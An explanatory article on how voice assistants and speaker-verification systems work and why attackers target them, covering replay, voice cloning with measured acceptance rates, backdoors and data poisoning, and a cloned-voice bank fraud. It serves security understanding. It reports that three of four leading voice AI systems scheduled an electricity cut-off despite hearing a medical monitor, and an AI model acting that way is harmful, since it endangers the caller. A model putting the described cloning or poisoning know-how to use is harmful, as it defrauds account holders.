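# Voice assistants and speaker verification as targets for attack and data poisoning

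## How does a machine recognise a spoken command or a speaker?

A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or Google Assistant, is software that acts on spoken requests. Companies now build similar agents to answer their telephones. A speaker verification system decides from a recording whether a speaker is who they claim to be, such as the holder of an account. Both rely on models that learn from large collections of recorded speech, so both are open to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training recordings or stored voice samples to make the system behave as the attacker wants.

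A recording contains both the words and the speaker's voice in one signal. A transcription model is trained to identify the words whoever says them, while a verification model is trained to pick out the features of a voice that stay the same whatever the person says.

### From "unlock the front door" to an open lock

An Echo speaker continually checks its microphone for a wake word, the word or phrase that makes an assistant start listening for a request, such as "Alexa" in "Alexa, unlock the front door." According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the device looks for acoustic patterns that match the wake word, and by default it neither stores audio nor sends any to the company's servers before it finds a match. The name "Alex", or somebody saying "Alexa" on the radio, can set it off by mistake, so the servers repeat the check with more computing power and end the audio stream if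 they find no wake word.

The microphone records speech as a series of numbers, commonly 16,000 a second, each measuring the air pressure at one instant. These numbers are hard to work with directly because the same word spoken twice never produces the same series. Software therefore cuts the recording into overlapping slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures how much energy each slice has at each frequency. The result is a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis. Vowels appear as stacked bands and an "s" as a smear near the top. The spacing and strength of the bands also differ from person to person, so software can use the same spectrogram to tell speakers apart.

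The next step depends on how much freedom the designers give the user. The simpler option is spoken-command recognition, often called keyword spotting, which sorts a short recording into one of a fixed list of words or commands. A neural network uses the spectrogram to score every entry on the list, such as "stop", "go", "lights on" and "none of these", and the device acts on the entry with the highest score. A wake-word detector is the smallest case, with only the wake word and "anything else" on its list. According to *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), engineers used to train a separate network for each such task.

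An assistant that matches speech against a fixed list of commands might recognise "unlock the front door" but probably not "could you get the front door for me". To handle free phrasing, an assistant needs speech-to-text, which transcribes whatever the user says. OpenAI's Whisper is a widely used speech-to-text model. Amazon transcribes each Alexa request and uses the transcript to interpret what the user wants and act on it.

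The assistant must then work out from the transcript which action the user wants (unlock) and on which device (the lock that the household has named "front door"). Newer assistants use a language model for this step. Alexa then sends the lock's software a message called an Unlock directive. According to Amazon's developer documentation, that software should reply once the lock has moved, send an interim reply first if the hardware needs more than five seconds, and report the lock's state as locked, unlocked or jammed.

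None of these steps checks who spoke. Amazon's main safeguard is to leave voice unlocking off until the owner turns it on. The lock maker Schlage tells customers that they must then set a four-digit PIN and say it aloud before the door will open, and that three wrong attempts switch the feature off again. Consumer Reports described the same default and spoken PIN when the feature came out. A spoken PIN tests the words and not the speaker, so anyone who has overheard it can repeat it.

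Alexa can also tell the members of a household apart. When a user sets up a "voice ID", Amazon builds an acoustic model of their voice from recordings they provide. According to Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?*, the benefits include personal messages and the option to let only recognised household members place orders. Amazon's *Add Personalization to Your Alexa Skill* warns outside developers that "Personalization isn't authentication" and tells them not to rely on a recognised voice where it is essential to know who a person is. Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles*, last updated in July 2026, requires a driver who wants to unlock a car by voice to use either a voice ID combined with a PIN or one-time password, or a separate PIN that the carmaker manages.

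### From a caller's voice to a yes or a no

Some systems identify a speaker by voice, such as those a bank might use to verify customers who phone. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MASTERKEY*, divide the life of such a system into three stages. First, a developer trains a model on recordings of many people so that it learns what distinguishes one voice from another. Next comes enrolment, when the bank records a customer once, runs the recording through the trained model and stores the output. Finally, when a caller claims to be that customer, the model processes a new recording of the caller's voice in the same way, and the system compares the two outputs.

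The output is a voiceprint, a list of numbers that researchers also call an embedding. In *Beyond Short Segments* (2026), the list has 192 numbers, however long the speaker talked. Enrolment does not take much speech; the system in *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) works from 12 to 60 seconds per person. A single number in the list means little to a human reader. The whole list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 192 dimensions, and the arrow's direction is what matters.

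Cosine similarity measures how closely two such arrows agree. As *Enkidu* (2025) sets out, one multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both arrows:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine similarity of two voiceprints runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same direction). If voiceprints had only two numbers, an enrolled customer's might be (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. A caller with (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and another with (5, 0) would score 15 / 25 = 0.60.

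Whether a score of 0.60 is enough depends on the acceptance threshold, the score above which the system accepts the claimed identity. *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* describes one threshold for all enrolled speakers. In *Inquesto Score* (2026), a test protocol for telephone agents, the agent checks the caller's first utterance against an enrolled voice with a threshold of 0.68, which would admit the first caller above and refuse the second. The protocol's designers tuned this threshold on their own test voices until it accepted every genuine caller and rejected every impostor. A different model distributes its scores differently, so it needs a different threshold.

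Verification is a one-to-one comparison. Speaker identification, which Alexa's voice ID performs within a household, compares a recording with everyone in a known set and picks the best match. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between closed-set and open-set identification, a difference that matters for security. Closed-set identification always picks someone from the known set, even when the speaker is a stranger, whereas open-set identification can return no match.

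Systems also differ in what they ask people to say. A fixed-phrase check uses the same words at enrolment and on every later call, which makes voices easier to compare but means an attacker needs to record and replay only one phrase. A provider can counter that by asking for a new phrase each time. A free-speech check accepts any words, so it can run in the background while the caller explains the problem, but the model must recognise the voice from sounds that may not be in the enrolment recording. Kamel and colleagues report that deployed systems often combine the two, with free speech for routine calls and a prompted phrase before a large transaction.

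### What the threshold trades away

Two recordings of one person never give identical voiceprints, because a cold, a cheap microphone or a noisy street changes the numbers. Two strangers can also sound alike. Genuine and impostor scores therefore overlap, and any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects.

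Imagine a test with 1,000 attempts by impostors and 1,000 by the right people. The figures are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Acceptance threshold | Impostors accepted | False acceptance rate | Genuine speakers refused | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 5% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.60 | 10 | 1% | 10 | 1% |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.1% | 60 | 6% |

At a threshold of 0.60 the two error rates are both 1%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate. Researchers like it because it summarises a model in one number without anyone having to choose a threshold. A bank using the model does have to choose one. If it gets 100,000 calls from real customers for every 1,000 from impostors, a threshold of 0.60 lets in 10 impostors and turns away 1,000 customers. Raising it to 0.70 keeps out nine of those ten impostors but turns away another 5,000 customers. *Scores Know Bobs Voice*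 (2026) describes two usual ways to set the threshold. One is to use the point where the error rates are equal, and the other is to minimise a weighted sum of the two rates, with weights based on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often it is likely to occur.

Current models do well on clean recordings. *ReDimNet2+* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) reports an equal error rate of 0.35% on four-second clips from the main trial list of VoxCeleb1, a standard benchmark of celebrity interviews. At that rate, the model accepts three or four impostors in 1,000. When the team degraded the same recordings in 26 ways, with noise, filters and telephone-style compression, the rate rose to 1.99%, while the rate for the public model they had started from rose from 1.60% to 7.21%. Short clips also seem to raise the error rate. The starting model's published rate is 0.29% on whole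 utterances, compared with 1.60% on the clean four-second clips, although Borodin and colleagues did not isolate how much of that gap comes from clip length.

All these rates describe ordinary strangers who speak in their own voices. They don't measure how often an attacker would succeed with a cloned voice or a backdoor, which is a hidden rule in the model that changes its output only when a certain signal is present. A system with an equal error rate of 0.35% could still accept such an attacker every time.

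### A transcript, or the sound itself

The assistant in the kitchen passed a transcript to the part that interprets requests. Many voice agents still work this way, using a language model to interpret the text. Engineers call this a cascade or chained pipeline. The newer alternative, an audio language model, takes sound directly as input. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) describes the usual design, in which an encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, a "projector" converts those into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model produces text.

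Developers can buy a chained pipeline or a single model that interprets the audio, decides what to do and speaks the answer. OpenAI offers both, and its *Voice agents* recommends the pipeline to developers who want to inspect or alter the text between stages, for instance to run a policy check before the agent replies. A third product, GPT-Live, uses a live voice model to hold the conversation and hands the reasoning to a separate backend, so the information the backend has about the speaker depends on what the voice model passes on.

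Whether a system works from a transcript or from the sound itself matters for the speaker's privacy and safety. A transcript keeps the words but drops the voice, and with it nearly every clue to the speaker's identity, age or mood, except what the words reveal. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) measured this loss on staged calls in which the sound should change what the agent does. The transcripts missed 35 of 36 second voices, such as someone coaching the caller, and 11 of 13 background sounds. Krčo and colleagues point out that in an audio language model, features such as speaker identity stay available all the way to the output, so the model's behaviour can depend on who is talking, with no transcript to show it.

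In a cascade, the speech-to-text model receives the sound, and its inner layers can retain traces of the speaker that its transcript omits. An audio language model, meanwhile, may carry information that it hardly uses. *Heard but Not Heeded*, which studied speaking style but not speaker identity, found that style was strongly present in the encoder of every model tested, but that later stages used it unevenly. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared the audio model Ultravox with a cascade built on the same language model by having both sort news stories by topic. When both got a story wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, which is consistent with the audio model in effect making its own transcript and working from that.

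Billa's models are now old, but the ones Mangla ran in September 2026 behave in a related way. He gave 23 systems the same calls as sound and as text, and tested whether the sound changed their actions more than it changed those of a words-only pipeline. Eleven systems passed. In one scene, a caller agrees to have the electricity cut off while a medical monitor beeps in the background. All four leading systems identified the monitor, but three of them scheduled the disconnection anyway. So information from the voice is available to an audio language model, but ordinary training only sometimes leads the model to act on it. An attacker who can retrain the model therefore has more information to exploit than its normal behaviour suggests.

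### Why the models need so many voices

Speech-to-text has to give the same transcript for the same words whoever says them. A model trained on one person would treat that person's accent as part of the language. Developers therefore train on very many speakers, and as Krčo and colleagues explain, this pushes the model to ignore who is speaking. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio. Amazon says it trains Alexa on requests from a diverse range of customers because Alexa must handle different dialects, accents, vocabularies and rooms. People review a very small sample of these interactions and correct errors, such as when Alexa mistakes "Austin" for "Boston" in a question about the weather.

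*Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026) explains that training rewards a verification model for placing recordings of one person close together and recordings of different people far apart, which makes cosine similarity a sensible score. The model needs many speakers because, with only a few hundred, it could learn to tell them apart by incidental differences, such as one speaker always using a poor microphone.

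The bank's customers enrol after the model has been trained, and the bank does not retrain it for each new account. The model therefore has to produce usable voiceprints for people whose voices were not in its training data, and researchers test it on such people. *Beyond Short Segments*, for example, trains on one collection of speakers and measures errors on another.

More recordings do not always make a model more accurate. When Borodin and colleagues trained their starting model further on a single large collection of YouTube speech, its error rate on clean recordings rose from 1.60% to 2.41%. Training with a broader mix of sources and longer clips lowered it to 1.10%, and later versions improved on that. Their final training pool drew on seven public collections with 63,934 speakers. Guo and colleagues point out that a provider that wants to serve customers of every age and accent generally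 needs data from outside. The provider cannot easily check that data by ear. Borodin's seven collections total about 8,675 hours, which would take almost a year to play without stopping.

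## How widely are voice assistants and voice authentication used?

Amazon (2026) announced on 28 October that "hundreds of millions of customers" were using the new Alexa experiences and talking to Alexa two to three times more. It did not define "customer", which could mean an account shared by a family or one person with several devices. Amazon also did not say whether the total includes people who only type to Alexa.

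Whether people type or speak matters because they can use Alexa for Shopping, which helps them buy from Amazon's store, without speaking. More than 400 million customers used it in the past 12 months, as Constantin reported that same week in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (2026). If Amazon counts it among the "new Alexa experiences", the hundreds of millions may include many people who have never spoken to an Echo.

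Amazon is also taking Alexa+, the version built on newer AI, to more countries. It has opened early access in India, where people already had more than 9 billion interactions with Alexa a year, according to Telecompaper's *Amazon launches AI-powered virtual assistant Alexa+ in India*. That is about 25 million a day, but the number of users may be much smaller because one person can make several requests a day. Free early access in Japan began on 29 October 2026. The Japanese news site Keitai Watch (2026) reported that the finished service will cost 3,000 yen a month, or nothing extra for members of Amazon Prime. Every Prime member in Japan will then have access to Alexa+, so the number of people with access will be a poor measure of how many use it.

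Apple said at its developer conference in June 2024 that people made 1.5 billion Siri requests a day. Google counted more than 650 million monthly users of its Gemini app in October 2025, but that app takes typed questions as well as spoken ones. Both figures are now old, and they can't be used to rank Apple, Google and Amazon because Apple counted requests, Google counted active app users and Amazon counted customers. Any count of cars with voice control would overlap with the counts for phones, because a driver may talk to the carmaker's own assistant or to Siri through a connected phone.

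A 2020 forecast by the market-research firm Juniper Research suggests much wider use. It predicted that people would use voice assistants on 8.4 billion devices by 2024, which is more devices than there are people. The figures above can't confirm this because they don't count devices. A device total can also grow without anyone changing their habits. A household with two phones, a tablet, a television and a speaker adds five to the total, even if nobody ever talks to four of them.

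### What a spoken request can set off

The security risk of a voice assistant depends more on what users let it do than on how many people use it. The newest Echo Dot has a built-in smart-home hub, so it can connect to thousands of compatible lights, locks and thermostats without extra equipment. One version of the larger Echo Studio has a camera. Its owner can hold up a box of cereal and have Alexa help reorder it, or view the room through the Alexa app while away.

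In the United States, people can ask Alexa for Shopping to edit a shopping list or gift registry, change delivery instructions, explain a charge or refund, or pause a repeat order. Constantin reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, argued to analysts that the assistant has an advantage over outside agents because it already has a customer's purchase history, shipping address and payment details. With these details stored, an attacker could place an order by voice without knowing the card number or the address.

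Phone assistants have long been able to send messages and place calls. More recently, they have become able to act through other companies' services. When Amazon introduced Alexa+ in February 2025, it gave the example of a broken oven. The assistant would find a repairer through the website Thumbtack, log in, arrange the visit and report back, all without supervision. According to Telecompaper, the Indian release also connects Alexa to a wider range of outside services and keeps track of a user's context across home and phone.

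Company announcements describe what an assistant can do, but people may not use it that way. Jassy said that few customers do much shopping through outside agents such as Meta's Muse, because the experience is "still not great". He had a commercial reason to say this, since Amazon had blocked Muse from its store about a month earlier. Likewise, the existence of thousands of compatible devices doesn't show how many households have turned on voice unlocking, which is off by default.

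The consequences of a false command vary. A household can usually cancel a wrong order before it ships, but it can't take back a message that someone has already read or undo having let in a burglar. Some commands, such as unlocking a car, require a second check, while others depend only on the assistant understanding correctly.

### Who checks identity by voice

Voice authentication has fewer users than voice assistants, but it protects tax records and bank accounts. Governments run the best-documented services. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, verified 1.5 million customers by voice in mid-2025, according to *Digital first services from HMRC*, a notice from the accountants' professional body ACCA. HMRC then offered the service much more widely. Its *Voice biometrics project screening equality impact assessment* (2025) schedules the service for callers about income tax deducted from wages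 from 7 July, Self Assessment from 4 August, Self Assessment debts from 18 August, Child Benefit from 22 October and National Insurance from 22 November. Callers who decline to leave a voiceprint go through the existing identity checks.

This is HMRC's second attempt at large-scale enrolment. By 2018 HMRC had collected 5.1 million voiceprints, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch (Biometric Update, *UK tax agency said to have collected 5.1 million biometric voiceprints*). The helpline asked callers to repeat "my voice is my password" and did not tell them that they could refuse by saying "no". *HMRC forced to delete five million voice files*, a 2019 news article, reports that the Information Commissioner told HMRC it had broken data protection rules, and that HMRC began deleting about five million records. HMRC kept the records of some 1.5 million people who had called since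 October 2018 and agreed to stay enrolled.

The number who stayed matches ACCA's figure for 2025. Either the service barely grew in six years or the two figures measure different things, such as people enrolled and people who still use it. Both are probably out of date because of the expansion since July 2025.

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) runs a similar service. To enrol, according to the ATO's *Voice authentication*, a caller enters their tax file number, says "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times, and then answers questions about information already in the office's records. Once they answer correctly, they can use their voiceprint to prove their identity on later calls. Australian Government Architecture's *Australian Taxation Office voice authentication solution* lists the service as available both by telephone and in the ATO app.

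The last step of enrolment is a weak point because the office has no earlier voiceprint to compare with and relies on the caller knowing the right facts. Someone who had stolen those facts could in principle enrol their own voice under a taxpayer's name, and the system would then recognise the thief as that taxpayer.

The only public count of Australian enrolments is from early 2018, when the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) held 3.4 million voiceprints. Biometric Update's *Australian tax office has collected 3.4 million voiceprints as government embraces biometrics* reported that the ATO had added half a million in six months and that the system had verified more than 4.8 million interactions since 2015. The average enquiry took 48 seconds less than before. The department that ran Centrelink, Australia's benefits service, also used voiceprints to identify callers. These figures are a poor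 guide to the service's size in 2026, but they show why the technology is attractive to organisations that handle many calls, since saving 48 seconds on each of a million calls frees more than 13,000 hours of staff time.

Banks reveal much less about usage. Voiceprints became popular for wealthy clients more than a decade ago, and several American and European banks, including Lloyds, later used them to speed up telephone logins. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a cloned voice to get into his own Lloyds account, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. Adoption continued after that. Bank of Ireland announced in May 2024 that it would add voice biometrics as part of a more than €34 million upgrade to its telephone and customer systems, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for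 phone interactions*. A year later Metro Credit Union, a Massachusetts lender with nearly 200,000 members, chose a product from Illuma, though the number of members who enrol could be far smaller.

Nuance, the supplier whose technology the ATO used, said its biometrics engine handled over 8 billion authentications a year, according to Biometric Update's *Nuance Gatekeeper fights fraud with biometric security authentication*. This older figure is the number of checks rather than the number of users, and a customer who rings weekly accounts for about fifty checks a year.

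In KQED's *Why does my bank want my voice to login*, James Lee of the non-profit Identity Theft Resource Center says banks want customers' voices because questions about personal details no longer prove much. Criminals can already find Americans' Social Security numbers, addresses and phone numbers. This is a fair argument for replacing those questions, but it also applies to enrolment. If a service uses the same questions to identify a new customer, an impostor who knows the answers could enrol their own voice in that person's name.

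### Amazon and Google leave, Microsoft comes back

While HMRC was expanding its service, the three largest cloud companies were cutting back theirs. Mitchell described this in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (2025). AWS announced its exit in *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*, and Microsoft announced another closure in *What is speaker recognition?*.

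| Product | What the company did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Connect Voice ID | Stopped taking new customers in May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support | AWS, Mitchell |
| Google Speaker ID | Removed all references to it from the Google website in July 2025 | Mitchell |
| Speaker recognition in Microsoft's Azure cloud | Set 30 September 2025 as the closing date | Microsoft |
| Microsoft's Nuance Gatekeeper | Cut the product team but had set no end date by August 2025 | Mitchell |

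Nuance, which makes Gatekeeper, held 80 to 90 percent of the voice authentication market when Microsoft bought it in 2022. Matt Smallman, a consultant whom Mitchell interviewed, was "95 percent sure" that Gatekeeper would be gone or look very different within five years.

People who follow the market give mostly commercial reasons for these exits, though voice cloning also played a part. Smallman thought that Amazon and Google had sold cheap, "good enough" products without the customisation, fraud watchlists or detection of synthetic speech that large banks need. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, the fraud consultant Simon Marchand blamed Amazon for investing too little in something it didn't understand. Smallman added that as synthetic speech became harder to detect, a break-in could do more damage to a company's reputation, which made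 a marginal product easier to drop.

Amazon referred its customers to Pindrop, a voice authentication specialist in Atlanta, and offered a way to move the biometric data of callers who had already enrolled. Pindrop had recently passed $100 million in revenue, though this included deepfake detection and fraud prevention as well as authentication. The withdrawals have moved some of the work from general cloud companies to specialists. A specialist may know far more about fraud, but when many banks depend on one supplier's model, poisoning that model's data could affect them all.

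Microsoft then reversed course and announced voice enrolment and verification for Dynamics 365 Contact Center, its call-centre software, in *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (2026), a notice dated 12 August. It planned a general release for 15 September. The next day, Microsoft issued a second notice under the same title that promised only a public preview on 31 August, so it is unclear how finished the product is. The feature works whether the caller is speaking to an AI agent or a human. Companies can use it for self-service transactions, where it is possible that no person hears the call.

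### Altman's warning and the NIST ban

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in Washington on 22 July 2025 that it terrified him that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authentication. "AI has fully defeated that," he said (Associated Press, *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive 'fraud crisis'*, Fortune, 2025). He expected a "significant impending fraud crisis" and called for new ways to verify people. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who was hosting the discussion, said that this might be something "we can think about partnering on", but she announced no rule for banks.

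Altman had reason to know how good cloned voices had become, because OpenAI had built its own voice-cloning tool. In April 2024, the company urged businesses to phase out voice-based authentication before the tool's release. Mitchell notes that OpenAI still had not released the tool sixteen months later. Altman's warning also drew attention to what his company could do, and the Associated Press account includes no test results to support the word "fully".

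In the same month, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took an equally firm and much more precise position in SP 800-63B-4, its standard for how people log in to government systems over a network. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) states: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." The capital letters mark a binding requirement. The same passage requires fake detection for face recognition and recommends it for irises and fingerprints, but it rules out voice however good the detector is.

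Their general reasons for limiting biometrics apply especially to voice. One is that a system's false acceptance rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". Another is that biometric traits are not secrets, and an attacker can often collect them online or without consent. Most people's voices are recorded in at least one voicemail greeting or video.

Cloned voices are probably a bigger obstacle than ordinary accuracy. The standard requires biometric systems to accept no more than one impostor in 10,000 and recommends that they refuse fewer than 5% of genuine users. On clean recordings, Borodin and colleagues' model accepted 35 impostors in 10,000 and refused the same share of genuine speakers. A stricter threshold might bring it within both limits, at least on clean audio. But any threshold that accepts the real customer would also accept a clone that scores as high.

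Temoshok and colleagues also recommend comparing biometrics on the user's device, because an attack on a central system can reach more people. A telephone service has little choice but to compare them centrally, since the caller may be using any phone.

The ban binds only US federal agencies. Private organisations may follow it voluntarily, and tax offices in Britain and Australia answer to their own governments. But the ban has begun to matter to suppliers. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has turned the new requirements into criteria that an assessor can check, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

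### "One layer among several"

Banks and suppliers generally hold that voice should never be the only check, though they have not answered Altman point by point. Three weeks after his speech, Mitchell wrote that voice biometrics would always be powerful as part of multi-factor authentication, which requires at least two different kinds of proof at login. In August, ABA Banking Journal (2026), the magazine of the American Bankers Association, similarly reported that banks typically use software for detecting generated speech as one layer of a broader process to protect wire transfers and other risky transactions. A bank can check both whether a voice is human, using this software, and whose voice it is on the same call.

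This is a reasonable reply to Altman, because a criminal with a perfect clone still fails if the bank also requires a code from the customer's phone. It falls short as a reply to NIST, because the standard already allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device that the user holds, so its ban on voice applies even when voice is the second factor. A bank could still treat an unfamiliar voice as a reason for suspicion without treating a familiar one as proof, which seems much easier to defend.

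Suppliers' products do not always follow the principle. According to Biometric Update, Illuma said its product would let Metro Credit Union's members access their accounts "with just their voice". Microsoft's new call-centre feature lets the company that buys the software decide whether to turn on one-time passwords and security questions. Every extra check takes up time that voice authentication was supposed to save.

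Some advisers to banks argue against requiring a second factor on every call. Gaelan Woolham, of the consultancy Capco, warns that requiring one by default could harm the customer's experience. He recommends asking for more proof only when other information about the customer, the call or the caller's behaviour looks suspicious. A caller whose voice matches and who does nothing unusual may then never face a second check.

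## Why do attackers target voice systems?

Voice systems probably attract attackers mainly because they accept input from anyone. A voice assistant acts on any sound that reaches its microphone and resembles a command, and a telephone verification system tests the voice of anyone who calls the number. A thief who wants to use someone's laptop, by contrast, has to touch it or break into it over a network. Other properties of voice systems add to their appeal, though some matter less than they first seem to.

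### Open microphones and public voices

In April 2017, a Burger King television advert asked Google's assistant what a Whopper was, and Google Home speakers in viewers' homes read out the answer. Google stopped the speakers from responding to the advert within hours. The advertisers had triggered the speakers with sound alone, without any other access to the homes. The drawback for an attacker is that people in the room also hear the command, so researchers have put a lot of work into commands that people can't hear or don't recognise.

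The microphone in a smart speaker stays on unless the owner mutes it, so an attacker can choose when to issue a spoken command, including when the house is empty. A fraudulent email, by comparison, has no effect until somebody opens it. The live microphone doesn't by itself let an outsider eavesdrop, since an Echo by default sends out no audio until it detects its wake word.

Most voice commands need no proof of identity, and few people would want to prove who they are before setting a timer. The exceptions tend to be the commands most useful to an attacker, such as unlocking a door, which requires a spoken PIN. Purchases are less protected, since restricting them to recognised voices is optional in Alexa.

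The bigger problem for verification systems is that a voice is public and permanent. An attacker may not need a recording. Kamel and colleagues describe a 2024 attack called Foice, which generated a voice from a single photograph of the target's face, using the statistical link between face shape and voice. It often got past voice checks in WeChat and Microsoft Azure, though it may not reproduce habits of speech that don't depend on anatomy.

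Customers can replace a stolen password, but if someone copies their voice, they can only enrol again with the same voice. Temoshok and colleagues mention "template protection" schemes, which let an organisation revoke a stored biometric much as it would a password, but add that few are available. These schemes would help if a thief stole a bank's database of voiceprints, but would do little against a thief with a good recording of the customer, because a clone made from it should match the new voiceprint as well as the old one.

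Victims may not notice an attack on a voice system. A device without a screen can't show its owner a list of what it has just done. It usually answers aloud and lights up, which would alert somebody in the room, but the attack can be missed if the room is empty or the attacker's first command turns the volume down. Telephone banking customers get even less warning. They aren't on the call when an impostor tries to enter their account, and may find out only when money is missing.

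Finally, one model can serve millions of people, so a flaw in it could expose all of them, depending on the attack. To break into accounts with cloned voices, a criminal needs a separate clone for each person. The shared model matters much more for what Kamel and colleagues call universal attacks, where the same added sound or method works for many speakers. It also matters for backdoors, since every customer of a poisoned model gets the same hidden rule.

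### Playing back a recording

The simplest attack on a finished verification system is to record the target's voice and play it back. According to Kamel and colleagues, researchers first got past early systems this way in the 1990s. The attacker needs a clear recording and a loudspeaker, but no knowledge of the model. The recorded voice is the target's own, so its voiceprint should match.

Temoshok and colleagues say that a login resists replay if it would be impractical to record a successful attempt and repeat it. Passwords fail this test because they are the same every time, while one-time codes pass. A fixed spoken phrase fails for the same reason as a password. A new phrase for each call passes, at least against someone who has only old recordings.

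The other defence is to detect the playback. A loudspeaker distorts speech slightly, and a replayed recording carries echoes from both the room where the attacker recorded it and the room where the attacker plays it. The 2017 round of ASVspoof, a public contest for systems that detect fake speech, focused on replays. The best entry had an equal error rate of about 6.7%, so it missed roughly one replay in 15 and wrongly flagged the same share of genuine recordings.

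That result is old, but the difficulty remains. *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection* (2025) reports that detectors still struggle in rooms unlike those in their training data. Suitable data is also scarce. The paper identifies ReMASC as the only dataset with real replays captured by four different microphone arrays in four environments, and proposes simulating the acoustics instead. Replay is therefore still an easy attack that a detector may miss, but it limits the attacker to words that the target has already said.

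### Making a voice say something new

Voice cloning removes that limit, so asking for a fresh phrase gives much less protection than it used to. *De-AntiFake* (2025) describes two ways to clone a voice. In text-to-speech, the attacker supplies the words as text. A model combines them with a list of numbers that represents the target's voice and produces a spectrogram, which a second model, called a vocoder, turns into sound. In voice conversion, the attacker speaks, and a model keeps the words but replaces the attacker's timbre with the target's.

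A voice-cloning model represents a speaker's voice as a list of numbers called an embedding, which is similar to a voiceprint. The model is therefore built to reproduce roughly the features that a speaker verification model measures. Many recent cloning models can imitate a voice that was not in their training data without further training, and people with no special expertise can download them or use them through commercial services.

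In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how often a verification model accepts cloned voices. They used recordings of 25 men and 25 women speaking Mandarin. They trained three freely available cloning systems on 20 minutes of each person's speech and had each system produce another 20 minutes in that person's voice. They set a strict threshold for the verification model, so that it accepted only one ordinary impostor in 10,000.

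| Cloning system | How it works | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the real speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Text-to-speech | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Text-to-speech | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Even the least successful cloning system was accepted more than 4,000 times as often as a stranger would be. Raising the threshold would not solve this, because the average Bert-VITS2 clone scores within the 0.6 to 0.8 range that Hong and colleagues give as usual for two genuine recordings of one person. A threshold that kept out most of these clones would also reject many real customers.

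The American login standard also sets one in 10,000 as the maximum error rate for the biometrics it allows. It separately recommends testing them with deliberate fakes, of which they should accept fewer than 7%. A voice system with the error rates in the table would meet the first limit but accept far more than 7% of fakes.

The experiment has limits. Although the paper's abstract refers to commercial systems, the team used a verification model it had trained on the public VoxCeleb recordings. The team also fed the clones to the model as digital files, without the compression and noise of a phone line. Twenty minutes of clean speech is far more than a voicemail greeting provides, though a company executive may well have that much online.

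Smaller samples can also produce a usable clone, but it is less clear how well such clones work against a verification model. Hong and colleagues list GPT-SoVITS as needing 30 seconds to two minutes of speech and about ten minutes of training. The commercial services they compared charge from about $0.73 to $645 a voice. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) repeats a claim that three seconds of audio are enough for an "85% voice match". That figure measures similarity rather than acceptance rate, so a bank can't use it to work out how many such clones its system would accept.

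Kamel and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which verification systems already accepted 80–90% of voices made with a commercial morphing tool from a few minutes of speech, while human listeners spotted the fakes only about half the time. The two experiments used different verification models, so comparing their percentages can't establish a trend, but attackers clearly need less skill now.

A bank can add a detector that looks for signs of generated speech. The best one that Hong and colleagues tested had an equal error rate of 0.83% on fakes from the three cloning systems it had trained on, but 24.84% on speech from eight other systems. The second test was small, with 169 fakes and 157 real recordings, though a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Background noise raised the error rate to 16.24%, and adding noise to the training data brought it back down to 2.55%. New cloning systems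 are harder to prepare for than noise, because the detector's developers may have no examples of their output.

### The €95 million fraud at Fideuram

The largest recent case involved no verification model. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, had his finance department send about €95 million abroad. The newspaper Corriere della Sera broke the story in September. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), the scam began with a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the group's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) adds that the message gave technical reasons why the payments had to go through Fideuram's treasury.

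A phone call followed, apparently from the managing partner of a large law firm's Italian office. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) recounts that Molesini knew the lawyer personally and thought it was his voice. Emails that seemed to come from the firm then supplied the account details. Deals of this size are normal for Fideuram, which manages about €450 billion, so the sum wasn't suspicious in itself.

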